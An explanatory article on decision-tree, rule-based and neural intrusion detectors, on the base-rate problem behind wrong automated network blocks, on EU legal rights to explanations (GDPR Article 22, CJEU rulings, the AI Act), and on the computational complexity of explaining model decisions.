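# Explaining decision-tree and rule-based intrusion detectors, and justifying automated network blocks

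## What happens when a security system blocks traffic by itself?

An intrusion detector labels network traffic as benign or malicious. Some detectors only raise an alert for a person to judge. Others also discard packets, reject traffic from an address or disconnect a machine from the network, often without prior human approval. A restriction that takes effect without that approval is an automated block. Someone may later have to explain the block to the people it interrupted, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the detector's model. Decision trees and rules consist of explicit conditions that a person can read. A neural network computes its output from many numerical weights, and explaining that output usually requires a second method.

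In larger organisations, the security operations centre (SOC) is responsible for explaining automated blocks. This team monitors the organisation's systems, assesses alerts and responds to them. The operator is the person, usually in the SOC, who runs the detector and is accountable for what it does. In *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), the American non-profit MITRE recommends that executives sign a charter giving the SOC its authority to act. MITRE also observes that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, which is one reason to automate some decisions.

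### From packets to a decision

Suppose a computer on the internet tries to connect to a company's web server. Under TCP, a protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, opening a connection takes three packets. The computer sends a connection request, the server acknowledges it, and the computer acknowledges the server's reply. Each packet has a header with the addresses of the sender and receiver, the protocol, and two port numbers, which direct the packet to the right program on each machine. Web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443.

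A sensor on the network sorts such packets into flows. A flow is the packets exchanged between two network endpoints in one conversation, and is summarised by a few figures such as duration, packet count and port. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for transmitting these summaries, defines a flow more broadly, as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the "5-tuple" of source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. The 5-tuple identifies only one direction of the traffic, so software has to join two records to describe the whole conversation.

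The system computes features from the flow records, which are the numbers the model takes as input. Some features describe a single flow. Others summarize many flows from one source over a period, such as how many connection requests it sent, what share of them completed, or how many different ports it contacted. The model turns these numbers into a label or a score, and another piece of software turns that output into an action.

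*SDNator is Not Another SDN Controller* (2026) describes a system that detects and blocks attacks with no person involved. Software switches stream packets to a controller, which passes them to a machine-learning detector called Kitsune. Kitsune returns the addresses to block, and the controller writes them into the switches' tables so that the switches drop packets from those addresses. The paper reports that this blocking made a clear difference during a simulated denial-of-service attack by Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices. Because the test ran in an emulated network, it doesn't show how often the system would block a legitimate source in practice.

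Other designs put the model inside the switch. According to the survey *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025), this reduces detection latency from milliseconds to nanoseconds. At that speed, a person can review a block only after it has happened. The survey includes decision trees and random forests among the models that engineers have fitted into switches. Trees suit the hardware because each step only compares a number with a threshold. *SpliDT* (2025) divides a tree into parts, applies them to successive windows of packets, and scales to millions of flows at the full speed of the link.

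### Detection, prevention and the range of responses

The standard vocabulary comes from the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide is old, but NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finalising it. An intrusion detection system is software that automates the search for signs of an incident. An intrusion prevention system can do the same and can also try to stop the incident. Administrators can usually switch off the prevention features, so the difference is often a matter of configuration. The term "intrusion detector" covers both kinds of system.

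How a sensor can block traffic also depends on its position in the network. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, which can therefore refuse to forward a packet. A passive sensor receives only a copy of the traffic. It can send both endpoints a forged request to end the connection, but NIST warns that this often arrives too late. Suricata, a widely used open-source detector, generally runs inline when it is in prevention mode. According to Suricata's *IPS Concept*, it then allows all traffic by default and discards whatever matches a blocking rule.

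The mildest response is an alert, which leaves the traffic alone. A rate limit is stronger. If somebody is misusing a protocol to flood a server or spread malware, an inline sensor can cap that protocol's share of the bandwidth, but the cap also applies to legitimate users of the protocol.

An intrusion prevention system can drop a single packet or the whole flow it belongs to, which ends that one conversation. In Snort 3, the detection engine in Cisco's firewalls, the action "drop" discards only the packet that matched, while "block" also discards the rest of the session. Suricata's *Exception Policies* make the same distinction. These policies apply when Suricata cannot finish its analysis, for instance because it has reached a memory limit or a parser has failed. In prevention mode they block traffic by default, so an operator can see a block that no detection caused.

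Dropping a host means refusing all traffic from an address. The sensor can do this itself or instruct a firewall, router or switch to do it. A whole office may share one address, so dropping the host instead of a single flow can cut off many other people.

The most severe of these responses is to isolate a machine. In 2007, NIST described moving a compromised computer to a quarantine network. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint introduced a recent version in preview in May 2026, according to the release note reposted in devicebase's *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026). Microsoft says isolation blocks all of a device's external connections except those to security services and any exclusions the customer has defined. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* adds that the feature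 is meant for end-user workstations and that isolation lifts automatically after a set period. Operators can also release a device sooner. The feature is meant to act only after Microsoft has correlated signals from devices, user identities, email and cloud applications into a single "high-confidence incident", not in response to one suspicious flow. The wider evidence is useful because data from the machines themselves is, in MITRE's view, generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion.

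Any response stronger than an alert is an automated block if nobody approves it first. Some sensors also offer a simulation mode, which records the action the sensor would have taken without carrying it out. NIST recommends using this mode to tune a detector before it can do any harm.

### The kinds of detector

A signature is a pattern someone has written to match a known threat. In Suricata and Snort, it is a rule with an action, a header that names the protocol, addresses, ports and direction, and a list of further conditions. Suricata's *Rules Format* gives an example that raises an alert when a machine on the home network sends a web GET request to an outside server and the requested address contains the word "rule". Changing the rule's first word from "alert" to "drop" makes it block the traffic instead. Signatures work very well against known attacks but poorly against altered ones.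 NIST gives the example of a signature for an attachment named "freepics.exe", which misses the same malware renamed "freepics2.exe". Signatures do help when someone must explain a block, because each was written with a particular threat in mind.

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to the features and gives its decision at the end of the branch reached. The tests and answers that lead from the top to one decision form a path. A learning algorithm chooses the tests using examples with known labels. It tries many possible splits ("is this feature above this threshold?") and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, which for two classes equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the malicious share of the group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sources are malicious, so the initial impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If a test on completed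 connections puts 95 malicious and 25 benign sources on one side and 5 malicious and 875 benign on the other, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.05. If a test on the number of ports separates 50 malicious and 10 benign sources from the rest, the average falls only to about 0.11, so the algorithm chooses completed connections. It then repeats the search inside each group until the group is pure or further splitting gains nothing. The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without looking ahead, and it selects thresholds only by how well they divide the training examples.

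If-then rules, like decision trees, can be learned from data. In a rule set, the rules have no order, and several may match the same traffic. In a rule list, the rules are checked in order and the first match determines the result, so each later rule has the implicit condition that no earlier rule matched. Any tree can be rewritten as a rule set, with one rule for each path.

Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and combines their votes. A boosted model adds trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors, and sums their scores. Ensembles are usually more accurate than a single tree, but a forest of 100 trees produces 100 paths for every decision, and no single path determines the outcome.

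Neural detectors pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, with weights learned in training. Kitsune, for example, consists of small neural networks that learn to reproduce the features of ordinary traffic. When they reproduce new traffic badly, Kitsune treats the size of the error as evidence of an attack. This kind of detector can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but its output is a number, and the operator has to find out what was unusual. As early as 2007, NIST noted that analysts using anomaly-based detectors often struggle to determine why an alert arose and whether it is valid.

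### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A model is readable in itself if a person can follow the computation that produces its decisions. With a small decision tree, the explanation is part of the model itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. One such method changes the features of a flow in small steps and records how the score changes. Another trains a surrogate tree, which is a decision tree that imitates the original model and that people can inspect. Either kind of post-hoc explanation can differ from what the model computes, and faithfulness is how closely the two match.

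Explanations also differ in how much they need to cover. An operator responding to a user's complaint about a block needs to explain one decision. An engineer who is about to turn on automatic blocking wants to know how the whole model will behave, including on future traffic. A model that is readable for one purpose may not be readable for the other. For example, a tree with 5,000 branches may explain any single block with a path of a dozen tests, but few people would understand the whole tree.

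### An example tree

The following small tree, with invented numbers, will serve as the running example. It examines one source address over a short period.

1. Did fewer than 10% of the source's connection attempts complete? If not, allow. If so, go to test 2.
2. Did the source send more than 200 connection requests per second? If so, block. If not, go to test 3.
3. Did the source contact more than 50 ports? If so, block. Otherwise, allow.

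The first test relies on ordinary clients finishing most of the connections they start. A flooder, which tries to exhaust a server with requests, does not need to finish them. A scanner, which tries one port after another looking for a way in, mostly reaches ports where nothing answers. Every test in this tree leads immediately to a decision on one side, so the tree is also a rule list.

| Source | Attempts completed | Requests per second | Ports contacted | Decision |
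|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooder | 3% | 900 | 1 | Block at test 2 |
| Scanner | 2% | 12 | 340 | Block at test 3 |
| Source doing both | 2% | 900 | 340 | Block at test 2 |

The flooder completes 3% of its attempts, which is under 10%, so it reaches test 2. Its 900 requests per second exceed 200, and the tree blocks it. The scanner also passes from test 1 to test 2, but its 12 requests per second are well below 200, so the decision depends on test 3, where its 340 ports exceed 50. The scanner's path has three entries, including the negative result from test 2 that the source did *not* send more than 200 requests per second.

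The source that both floods and scans completes 2% of its attempts and sends 900 requests per second, so the tree blocks it at test 2 and never applies test 3. Its path through the tree is identical to the flooder's, so an operator who saw only the path would learn about the flood but not that the source had also tried 340 ports.

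## Why does an automated block need a reason, and who is owed it?

Attacks make up a tiny share of most network traffic, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the flows it blocks. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector blocks 99% of the malicious flows and 0.1% of the benign ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it blocks 99 malicious flows and about 1,000 benign ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it blocks about 100 benign flows, and roughly half of its blocks are correct.

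The calculation is an instance of Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of all flows that are malicious. Let *d* be the share of malicious flows that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

share of blocks that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example, *b* is 0.0001. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct blocks only from 9.0% to 9.1%, so nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering *f*. For 99% of the blocks to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign flow in a million.

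Statisticians call the neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes low base rates as a primary driver of alert fatigue, two decades after Stefan Axelsson set out the problem for intrusion detection. It cites a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If a SOC blocked traffic on every such alert, only about one block in 10,000 would be correct. That is an extreme case, since operators usually demand stronger evidence for a block than for an alert, and the figure comes from a single organisation.

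The formula also leaves out how the mistakes are distributed. A nightly backup or a newly installed application can trigger the same error thousands of times, so 1,000 wrong blocks a day might mean 1,000 people interrupted once each, or one office that can't work at all. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an operator can tell them apart only by looking at what the detector blocked and why.

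### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong block

While an alert waits for an analyst, an intruder can copy files or move on to other machines. This is the main argument for letting the detector act alone. Ndichu and colleagues quote IBM's 2024 estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average, though that figure covers the whole breach, not just the delay for review.

Wrong blocks can also do harm. In *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023), Willinger, Gupta and colleagues write that a wrong decision by a network model can lead to lost revenue, unhappy customers, terminated service contracts and the shutdown of services a business depends on. They give these risks as a reason network operators have been reluctant to deploy models they can't inspect.

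If an operator can put numbers on the two costs, the point at which blocking becomes worthwhile follows directly. Let *p* be the probability that a flow is malicious. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong block, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* ≥ *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

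where *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, or missed attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use this threshold with a missed attack costing ten times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Their ratio suits their setting, in which the system only decides whether to pass an alert to an analyst, and a false alarm wastes some of that analyst's time. A wrong block also interrupts whoever was using the connection, so the ratio for blocking may be much lower. Even at ten to one, the first detector in the example does slightly more harm than good, because its 99 correct blocks prevent 990 units of harm and its 1,000 wrong ones cause 1,000. If a wrong block does as much harm as a missed attack, the share of blocks that must be correct rises to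 50%. The detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% then narrowly fails too, with 49.7% correct.

In practice, both harms vary in size. Mistakenly dropping one flow from an unknown scanner does very little harm, whereas mistakenly isolating a hospital's database server could do a great deal.

### Blocking an address that many people share

One IP address can be shared by far more people than work in a single office. Internet providers are short of addresses in the older IPv4 format, so many put large numbers of customers behind one public address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

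In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed measured the effect using data from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. They trained a boosted tree model to identify shared addresses, using addresses whose type they could establish from public sources, and it classified 98% of the test addresses correctly. They then compared how Cloudflare's systems and customers treated shared addresses with how they treated the others.

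CGNAT addresses appeared to send, if anything, less bot traffic than other addresses. On average, Cloudflare labelled 7% of requests from a CGNAT address as coming from bots, against 13.1% for other addresses, though the medians were almost equal at 4.8% and 4.7%. Yet CGNAT addresses were rate-limited three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think sharing is the likely cause, since an address with hundreds or thousands of users is more likely to trigger a rule designed for one user. They expect developing regions to be affected most, because providers there have fewer addresses per user, and they found more clients behind each shared address in Africa than elsewhere.

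The study is a limited measure of harm because it counts restricted addresses rather than people who lost access, and because a rate limit is milder than a full block. Still, it is direct evidence that rules about addresses unevenly affect people who did nothing wrong.

The example tree from the previous section would make the same mistake. Suppose 500 subscribers share an address and together send 50 connection requests per second, completing 98% of them. One infected machine behind the same address sends another 900 per second and completes 3%. The address now completes 8% of its requests, below the 10% limit, and sends 950 per second, above the limit of 200. The tree therefore blocks the address, and all 500 subscribers lose service. Its stated reason accurately describes the address's traffic, but supports action against only the infected machine.

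### What people use a reason for

Somebody has to decide whether a block should stand. In the first example, a reviewer spending five minutes on each of the 1,099 daily blocks would need about 92 hours a day. Reasons make the work manageable if they let the reviewer handle many blocks together. Suppose 600 of the blocks came from test 3 of the example tree, the test for contacting more than 50 ports, and all 600 involved the company's own vulnerability scanner, which contacts many ports by design. The reviewer could reverse all 600 at once and leave the others in force.

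The engineer who maintains the detector needs the same information to keep the error from recurring. Reversing the 600 blocks helps today, but the scanner will run again tomorrow and trigger more blocks unless someone exempts it or changes the test. With only a list of wrong decisions, the engineer could retrain the model on corrected examples and hope that the error goes away. Willinger and colleagues favour decision trees partly because an expert can examine one to find out when it works and when it doesn't.

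A person whose traffic is blocked usually wants to know what to do next. They may need to clean an infected laptop, fix a program that keeps retrying a failed connection, or complain that the operator has made a mistake. The message "Our security system blocked your traffic" doesn't help them decide which to do, and a list of feature values wouldn't help most people either.

An auditor, regulator or court may review the block months later and ask whether the operator had good grounds at the time. By then the engineers may have retrained the model, and a reason generated from the new version may differ from the one that led to the block. An operator who expects such a review has to save the reason when the block happens.

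### When an error rate may be enough

There is a serious case for caring less about reasons. A person whose connection fails wants it back, and may be better served by an operator who makes few mistakes and undoes them quickly than by one who makes more mistakes and explains them well. Willinger and colleagues argue that understanding how a model works is generally unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as spam filtering, where people expect a few wrong decisions, the consequences are small, and developers can fix the errors in a later version.

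Reversing wrong blocks quickly can matter more than making fewer of them. A detector that makes 100 wrong blocks a day, each lasting four hours, causes 24 times as much interruption as one that makes 1,000 wrong blocks a day, each lasting one minute. Explanations can also do harm. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which users placed too much trust in models that seemed interpretable, even when the predictions were unreliable. They treat explanations as extra context for a decision, not as the main signal of trust.

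Much depends on whether the operator knows the error rate. To confirm with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one benign flow in a million, the operator must test it on about three million flows known to be benign and find no errors. Few operators have labels of that quality for their own traffic. Blocking also removes some of the evidence, because once the system drops a flow at its third packet, the operator can't see whether it would have turned out to be harmless. Developers therefore often measure error on data held back from training. Willinger and colleagues object that such data comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model can score very well on it and fail on a real network.

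An average can also make it hard to see who is affected by the errors, as the shared addresses show. Reversal is quick only if something triggers it. A timer can lift every block after a minute without anyone judging whether it was correct, but it also lifts the correct blocks, so the attacker can try again. Reversing only the wrong blocks requires a way to identify them, so a reason is still needed.

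The counter-argument therefore holds best for narrow and brief restrictions, such as dropping one flow that the client can immediately reopen. For these, monitoring the error rate and letting blocks expire automatically probably does more good than explaining each block. The argument is weak for blocks that cover a whole address, cut off a machine or last until someone intervenes. Willinger and colleagues treat all of network security as high-stakes, which seems too broad because responses can vary so much in severity.

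### What European law requires

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

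No human approves an automated block beforehand, so it will usually count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article's other conditions are harder to meet. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a company whose server is blocked has no rights under Article 22. An IP address can be personal data if someone can link it to an individual, but when 500 subscribers share one, it is unclear whether blocking it is a decision about any of them. The block must also have a significant effect. Dropping a flow that reconnects a second later very likely doesn't, while locking someone out of their bank account or cutting off their home internet for a week might well.

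Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest for processing personal data, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include stopping denial-of-service attacks. Recitals are introductory passages that guide how courts read a law without creating duties themselves. Recital 49 helps an operator justify inspecting traffic and acting on the result, but it doesn't exempt security systems from Article 22, and it doesn't mention explanations.

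Where Article 22 does apply, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator, relying on an automated credit assessment, had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. The assessment company later gave her information that suggested her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

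The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The main purpose of that right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court said a company can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This resembles what computer scientists call a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose change could have led to a different decision.

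Under the ruling, the law sets a standard for the explanation but leaves the choice of intrusion-detection model open. An operator with a neural detector can't answer a valid request by saying that the model is too complicated. An operator with a decision tree also can't assume that printing the path is enough, since a path with a dozen tests on packet statistics is the kind of step-by-step description that the court found inadequate.

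An earlier CJEU ruling may extend the duty to other companies. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. Security firms sell reputation scores for internet addresses, and network operators use them to block traffic. By analogy, a firm that sells such scores might owe an explanation even if it blocks nothing itself. Both rulings concern credit, so whether they apply to network blocks is not settled law.

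Article 22 may also change. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) interprets a European Commission proposal to mean that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped this change. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

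### The AI Act and its exclusion for cybersecurity

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the changes, shows Article 86 unchanged.

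Most intrusion detectors fall outside the right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III of the Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, as high-risk uses. Under Recital 55 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*), a component intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as a safety component. Article 86 also excludes the whole infrastructure category, so even if a court decided that a detector was a safety component, the people it blocked would gain no right to an explanation under that article.

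A blocking detector is less certain to count as a safety component than the recital suggests. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition because the old wording risked treating systems as high-risk when their dangers did not justify it. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. But the definition still also covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A detector could do that by wrongly cutting the link between a control room and a power station.

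The official examples don't resolve the point. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page accompanying its draft guidelines, places an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks outside the high-risk category. That system alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The page has no example of a detector that blocks traffic by itself. The question affects the developer's other duties, since the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, but not the exclusion from Article 86.

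Article 86 could still apply through one other entry in Annex III, which covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. If an employer buys a detector to watch for staff misconduct and disciplines an employee because of its output, that employee may have a right to an explanation. The right would arise from using the system to manage people, so an ordinary block on the employee's traffic wouldn't create it.

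These laws don't entitle a business to an explanation when its traffic is blocked by mistake, and Articles 22 and 86 don't entitle a person to one when the inconvenience is too small to count as significant. The laws also don't entitle the SOC to an explanation from its detector's vendor. Operators who want one have to ask for it when they buy the product, and their business customers have to negotiate for explanations in service contracts.

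### How much to tell the blocked party

An explanation that helps an honest user fix a problem can also help an attacker. If the operator of the example tree told a blocked client that the limit was 200 requests per second, both a legitimate client and a flooder could slow down to stay under it. In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues found that explanations of an intrusion detector's decisions can help attackers who gain access to them avoid detection. This puts security in tension with the CJEU's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result, because attackers want that information too.

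Withholding explanations from everyone is a poor policy. When 9% of blocks are correct, about ten of every eleven blocked flows are benign, so silence mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. But if 99% are correct, nearly every explanation goes to an attacker, and the operator has much better reason to say little in the automatic notice and leave the rest to an appeal.

Giving different people different amounts of detail is more workable. Operators need the exact conditions and measurements, because they have to reverse blocks and repair the detector. Auditors need the same material under a duty of confidentiality, along with records of how often each rule has been wrong. The blocked party can receive a plainer account that omits the precise thresholds but gives the general kind of behaviour that led to the block, when the block began, how long it will last and how to have a person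 review it.

The CJEU set up a similar arrangement for trade secrets and other people's data. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A vendor's detection thresholds might qualify as trade secrets, but an operator with a duty to explain couldn't refuse every request on that ground. The GDPR lets legislators restrict these rights for certain purposes, so a specific security law could produce a different result.

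Operators can also explain more to people they can identify. An employee or paying customer who calls the help desk is easier to identify than someone at an anonymous address. But if an intruder controls the employee's laptop, the intruder can also read any detailed message on its screen, so the help desk should explain the block over the phone or in person.

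## Why is a decision tree easier to explain than a neural network?

Before deciding how much to tell a blocked user, an operator needs to know why the detector blocked the traffic. With a decision tree, a person can find out by repeating the computation. For the flooder in the running example, the whole computation is two comparisons, one for completed connections and one for the request rate. An operator who lists them has reported exactly what the model did, although for some paths the list would include tests that made no difference to the result.

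The simplest neural network is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a perceptron gives a source 2 points for completing few connections, 1 for a high request rate and 1 for contacting many ports, and blocks it at 3 points or more. The flooder scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the perceptron blocks it. This perceptron makes the same decision as the example tree in every case.

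That sum is easy to follow, but most neural detectors have hidden layers, whose neurons pass their outputs on to other neurons. A network with 40 features and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 6,700 weights. Each neuron in the first hidden layer combines all 40 features, and each neuron in the second combines all 64 of those results. A single weight doesn't correspond to any statement about the traffic, because its effect depends on the other features and on the weights in later layers.

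### Working through a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He points out that a tree can grow much faster than the work needed for one decision. In a balanced tree, each extra level of tests doubles the number of leaves, the end points that hold the decisions, but adds one test to each path. A tree with 12 levels of tests has 4,096 leaves, but each decision takes only 12 tests.

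An analyst can also follow a test without understanding it. Lipton notes that a model's parts make intuitive sense only if its inputs do. An analyst knows what it means for a source to complete fewer than 10% of its connections. A threshold on the variance of the time between returning packets is just as easy to apply, but the analyst may learn nothing from it about what the source was doing.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019) tested how well people can work through models by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had fully tried. Each participant received a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For each model, participants calculated the output for one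 input, then predicted the output after a small change to that input, with no blanks for redoing the calculation. Random guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed input, participants' results for the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some participants also needed more than 30 minutes to work through a network, longer than anyone in a SOC could spend on one alert.

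The networks had at most five features and a hidden layer of only three neurons, so the gap would probably be wider for a real detector. But participants saw the tree as a diagram and the network as a worksheet of sums, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't understand the worksheet. Even with the trees, participants got nearly a quarter of the answers wrong, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations in the tree rose.

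### Three questions about a decision

A computer can run a decision tree or a neural network almost instantly, so a SOC doesn't need people to run its models. The harder part of explaining a block is determining what the detector would have done with different traffic, such as whether it would still have blocked the source if it had contacted fewer ports, or whether any change would have prevented the block.

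*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation such questions require. For a given question, it counts one type as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type falls into an easier complexity class. It assumes features with yes-or-no values, such as the answers to the tests in the example tree. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses the same framework and notes that many of its own results also hold for numerical features.

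Three of the questions are especially useful for explaining a block:

- The sufficiency check asks whether some given facts about the source fix the decision, whatever its other features are. If they do, they form a sufficient reason.
- The smallest-reason question asks whether any sufficient reason has at most *k* facts.
- The smallest-change question asks whether changing at most *k* features could reverse the decision. The smallest such set of features is the shortest contrastive explanation.

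A program can check whether the given facts are sufficient by starting at the top of the tree. At each test, it follows the matching branch if the facts include the answer, and both branches if they don't. The facts are sufficient if every leaf it reaches has the same decision.

If the only known fact about the flooder is that it completed few connections, test 1 leads to test 2. The request rate is unknown, so the program follows both branches. One leads to a block. The other leads to test 3, where the port count is also unknown and the source could still reach "allow", so the single fact is not sufficient. With the high request rate added, test 2 can lead only to a block, so the two facts together are sufficient.

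| Known facts | Leaves still reachable | Sufficient for a block? |
|---|---|---|
| Few completed connections | Block at test 2, block at test 3, allow at test 3 | No |
| High request rate | Allow at test 1, block at test 2 | No |
| Few completed connections, high request rate | Block at test 2 | Yes |
| Few completed connections, many ports | Block at test 2, block at test 3 | Yes |

Neither of the flooder's two facts is sufficient alone, so together they are an irreducible reason, meaning a sufficient reason from which no fact can be removed. The check visits each test and leaf at most once, so it takes no more than 8,191 visits even in the tree with 4,096 leaves.

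A neural network has no leaves to inspect. If the facts fix 10 of its 40 yes-or-no features, the other 30 can take about a billion combinations of values, and any one of them might change the decision. Some methods can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

The smallest change in a tree is also easy to find. The program works upward from the leaves and calculates, at each test, how many features would have to change for the source to get the other decision from there:

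cost at a test = min(cost of the branch taken, 1 + cost of the other branch)

A leaf scores 0 if it has the other decision and infinity if it has the same one, and each test result that has to change adds 1. For the source that both floods and scans, test 3 scores 1 because the source would need to contact fewer ports. Test 2 scores 2 because the branch the source took always ends in a block, so it would have to lower its request rate and also contact fewer ports. Test 1 scores 1 because the source could complete more connections and be allowed immediately, while keeping its low completion rate would score 2. The smallest change is therefore to complete at least 10% of its connections.

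This count measures how many features change but not by how much. Lowering the request rate from 900 to 200 counts as one change, and so does lowering it from 201 to 200.

### How the costs compare

Barceló and colleagues proved the following results for trees and for networks with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | P | coNP-complete |
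| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete |

P is the class of problems that some method can always solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the power is 2, for example, doubling the size of the tree makes the method take about four times as long.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the smallest input change that alters a neural network's decision, the evidence is the altered input, which the computer can run through the network to see whether the decision differs. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for one of them would provide a fast method for all the others.

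A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. If a set of facts about an input doesn't determine a network's decision, a single input that shares those facts but gets the other decision proves it. To confirm that the facts are sufficient, the computer has to rule out every such input. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP.

To find a small sufficient reason for a neural network's decision, a program has to both search through possible sets of facts and rule out every counterexample for each set. This problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP questions.

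All three questions fall into an easier complexity class for trees than for networks. This comparison depends on standard assumptions, such as P and NP being different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Neural networks are hard to explain because they can compute any logical formula. A neuron can add up *n* inputs that are each 0 or 1, subtract *n* − 1 and replace any negative result with zero. The output is 1 only if every input is 1, which is a logical "and". Another neuron can compute "not" as 1 − *x*, and combining these two operations gives every other logical formula.

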